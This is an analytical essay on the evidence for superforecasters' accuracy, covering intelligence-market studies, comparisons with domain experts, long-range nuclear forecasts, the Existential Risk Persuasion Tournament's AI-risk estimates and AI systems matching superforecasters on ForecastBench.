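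The agencies' considered judgments appear in written reports, which seldom contain numbers. Researchers with access to classified material tried to compare these judgments with the ICPM's forecasts. They took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports, each written jointly by experts from several agencies, and posted them as questions on the market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability implied by each forecast. On average, the ICPM gave the actual outcome a probability of about 70%, while the analysts' interpretations of the reports gave it about 58%.

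Fresher news explains at most part of the market's lead. Its users had newer information because they began forecasting between 13 and 237 days after a report came out. But the lead was no larger when the delay was longer, and it remained when the readers took recent events into account.

Mandel (2019) raised a more serious problem in *Too Soon to Tell*, a commentary on the study. The readers had written down their own forecasts for the same questions before they opened a report, and these forecasts seem to have influenced how they interpreted it. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also produced more accurate interpretations, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The measured accuracy of the reports therefore partly reflected the readers' own forecasting accuracy.

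The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. This makes it impossible to say how well the reports' authors could forecast. It also suggests that an official relying on such a report might have come away with almost any probability, which is a weakness in the reports whatever their authors believed.

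Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts, made alone before they read the reports, were about as accurate as the ICPM's (0.194 against 0.188 on the 0-to-1 scale). Their score improved to 0.150 after they read the reports, but their lead over the market was not statistically significant. A market that only matches analysts working alone gains little from pooling their forecasts. This strengthens the suspicion that GJP beat a weak method of combining analysts' views.

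Mandel proposed a cleaner test. The agencies would give the same questions to the ICPM and to analysts working in their usual way, and some of those analysts would state numerical probabilities from the start. The ICPM closed the year after he published the proposal.

### Forecasters and domain experts

There is even less evidence from outside intelligence work. Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts in a subject. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. But they found few studies that tested forecasters against experts, and most of those were poor. Some of the experts had goals other than accuracy, and some studies had too few experts to form a good crowd. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

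Only one project, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. On 217 questions about infectious diseases, the experienced forecasters did about 3% better than the experts. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. IFP points out that the experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues. The forecasters' advantage over typical experts may therefore be larger.

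Leech also corrected the common reading of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* as evidence that well-informed amateurs can match experts. The "dilettantes" who did as well as the specialists were experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own fields. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

Inside information can also matter a great deal. US intelligence warned of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine from early December 2021 and later called the risk very high. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, shortly before the invasion. Analysts with secret sources should have the greatest advantage on this kind of question. But this is a single case, and Metaculus is open to anyone, so it is not direct evidence about superforecasters.

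Leech and Yagudin tentatively concluded that the best forecasters have a small advantage over experts in the fields that researchers have studied. They were less sure about technical subjects. For example, they thought expertise might help substantially in machine learning, because predicting what new systems will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work, but they were only 40% confident of this.

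Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc replied that it was hard to draw conclusions about superforecasters from the review because most of its studies did not include them. He added that combining forecasters with experts gives the best results. His first point is correct, but it doesn't help the company's case much, because studies too weak to show that experts match superforecasters can't show that superforecasters are better either. His second point has some support from the disease project, where the most accurate people had both kinds of experience.

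## Tests since 2015, longer horizons and AI risk

Most of the evidence so far comes from IARPA's questions, which typically closed within a few months. Later studies used other questions, other people and longer periods. In 2022, superforecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe.

### Later forecasting tournaments

Good Judgment Inc runs Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can make forecasts. Christopher Karvetski (2021), who works for the company, compared the website's users with superforecasters in *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance*. Over six years, the company had put the same 108 questions to both groups. For each question, Karvetski calculated each group's average Brier score on every day when members of both groups made forecasts. Superforecasters averaged 0.166 on the 0-to-2 scale and the website's users averaged 0.259, so the superforecasters'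 error was 36% lower. Pooling each group's forecasts narrowed the lead to 25% (0.146 against 0.195), much as it had in GJP's data.

Out-of-date forecasts can't explain this lead, because Karvetski compared only forecasts entered on the same day. But the comparison group was weak, since the average website user answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, while the average superforecaster answered 25. The company was also testing its own product. Superforecasters evidently stayed well ahead of casual forecasters after 2015, but their lead over equally committed people may be smaller.

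IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research teams tried to combine human judgment with statistical models. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to the teams, so no team could win by recruiting better people, as GJP may partly have done. In 2018, the first season, 559 of one team's volunteers made forecasts on a set of 188 questions. Intelligence tests helped the team's researchers pick out good forecasters at the start, but past accuracy became the better guide as questions closed. This fits GJP's finding that accuracy is a fairly stable trait, though the competition did not test superforecasters.

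The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) ran a forecasting tournament from 2017 to 2020. One question was whether Russian military aircraft would violate Norwegian airspace within a year. *FFI's forecasting tournament* (FFI, 2022) reports 1,375 participants and 240 questions. Participants worked alone and without training, and could forecast only in the first week after a question appeared. *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* (Paal) puts the average forecasting horizon at 521 days, about four times as long as GJP's.

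The 60 best Norwegian forecasters had a standardised Brier score of −0.36, almost the same as the −0.37 of GJP's superforecasters on their first forecasts. FFI suggests that there may be a limit to how accurately anyone can predict politics, and that organisations can reach it simply by finding the right people, but the comparison is too weak to support this. FFI appears to have scored the top 60 on the same 150 questions it used to decide the winners, which were those that had closed by the end of 2020. Their score therefore includes good luck, whereas GJP tested its superforecasters on new questions. Equal standardised scores from different tournaments also don't imply equal accuracy.

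In a cleaner test using the same data, the 100 people who did best on the first 25 questions stayed ahead on the other 125. GJP's best ordinary volunteers had also stayed ahead.

### Forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Superforecasters' accuracy over decades is not yet known, because GJP began only in 2011. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence. It scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997.

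Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers classed 15 people as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists in borders, based on their careers and publications. They compared each set of specialists with the other participants, whom they called generalists but who were not superforecasters.

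The proliferation specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 on the 0-to-1 scale, 40% lower than the generalists' 0.057. For the three countries that went on to test weapons and declare them (India, Pakistan and North Korea), the specialists' average 25-year forecasts were between 71% and 75%, and the generalists' between 51% and 54%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. They scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

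*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how often people gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. On proliferation, the specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. The researchers favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to outsiders. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, but borders change for many local reasons.

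This is weak evidence for any general rule. The specialists' success depends on three countries, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that it may be a fluke. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, the kind of distinction that matters for human extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

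The Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock belongs to, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good explanations.

Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive:

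| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

AI experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were about six times as high as superforecasters' estimates, and their estimates for AI-caused extinction were about eight times as high. Eighty-eight superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

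The two groups disagreed about how dangerous powerful AI would be, as well as how soon it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

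The teams' written arguments suggest why. Sceptics thought killing almost everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others answered that an AI system could use engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

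The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. The best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts.

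This is weak support for the lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. That advantage may have little to do with the ability to predict what AI will do.

### How the XPT's early forecasts turned out

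By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend.

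Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further off. The institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
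| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four of these events depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they are closer to a single surprise, which would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by only about 3 to 1. If the events were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

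Superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. GJP's superforecasters had also slightly underestimated the chance of change.

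The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. So far, then, the accuracy results give no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates. A real link could have gone undetected, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise using at least 100 questions to identify the best forecasters.

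### Whether to defer to superforecasters on AI risk

The main argument for deferring to superforecasters is that they have a measured record of accuracy and most AI experts don't. They are also used to starting their forecasts from how often similar events have happened, and Hadshar suggests they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. People who study a danger for a living may have chosen the subject because it worried them, and they have a professional interest in its being seen as important.

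That last concern is reasonable, but in the one long-range study that tested it, nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than generalists did. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate it.

The main argument against deferring to superforecasters is that their record comes from a different kind of question, mostly about political and economic events over months, with regular feedback. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and nobody could score a forecast of it if it happened. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves describe forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Leech and Yagudin had suspected that expertise might matter more in machine learning, and the XPT's results on AI progress suggest the same.

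There is also a mathematical problem, because Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. Take many unrelated events that each have a true chance of 3%. One forecaster always says 3% and another always says 0.4%, roughly the XPT's two medians for extinction. Call the true chance p and the gap between the forecasts d, which is 0.026. On the 0-to-1 scale:

- the better forecaster's expected lead per question is d² = 0.0007
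- the standard deviation of that lead from one question to the next is 2d√(p(1 − p)) = 0.0089

Over n questions, the average lead has a standard error of 0.0089/√n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 690

Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes about 700 independent questions, more than ACE asked in four years. This sevenfold difference in risk is about as hard to detect as the difference between 50% and 42%. Counting how many of the events happened would take fewer questions, since 100 questions should produce about three events, while the second forecaster would expect fewer than one. But IARPA reportedly avoided questions with such unlikely outcomes, so GJP's record has few cases to count.

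Superforecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. The experts have no record of forecasting extinction either. Their better forecasts of AI progress are evidence about how fast AI will improve, but much of the disagreement is about whether very capable AI would kill everyone.

Someone who trusts superforecasters on that second point but thinks they were wrong about the speed of progress can use their conditional estimate. Assuming AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%. That is more than four times the estimate the same people gave without the assumption, but still well below the experts' 6%.

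The XPT's estimates are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No revised superforecaster median for AI catastrophe or extinction appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

Superforecasters have again tended to underestimate AI progress in newer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had done better.

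Superforecasters were less cautious about AI's progress in forecasting itself. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of those who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little because of how the benchmark works.

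### AI systems that match superforecasters

That benchmark, ForecastBench, scores AI systems against superforecasters on two kinds of question. "Dataset questions" come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and "market questions" come from public forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time a named system had done so.

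The institute treats this as evidence that AI has caught up with the superforecasters, not that it has overtaken them. The margins of error overlap widely. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and had hardly updated their forecasts. The company also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they could see, noting that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

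The objection about teams and updating is sound. The superforecasters in ForecastBench worked without these two usual advantages, so the comparison can't show that AI matches them at their best. Copying market prices is a less convincing explanation for the leading result, because a system that only did that would have scored worse than both Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July finding when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

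Metaculus has more recent human forecasts, though they come from its own professional forecasters, not from a superforecaster team. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead over AI to support its case, but that lead has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system.
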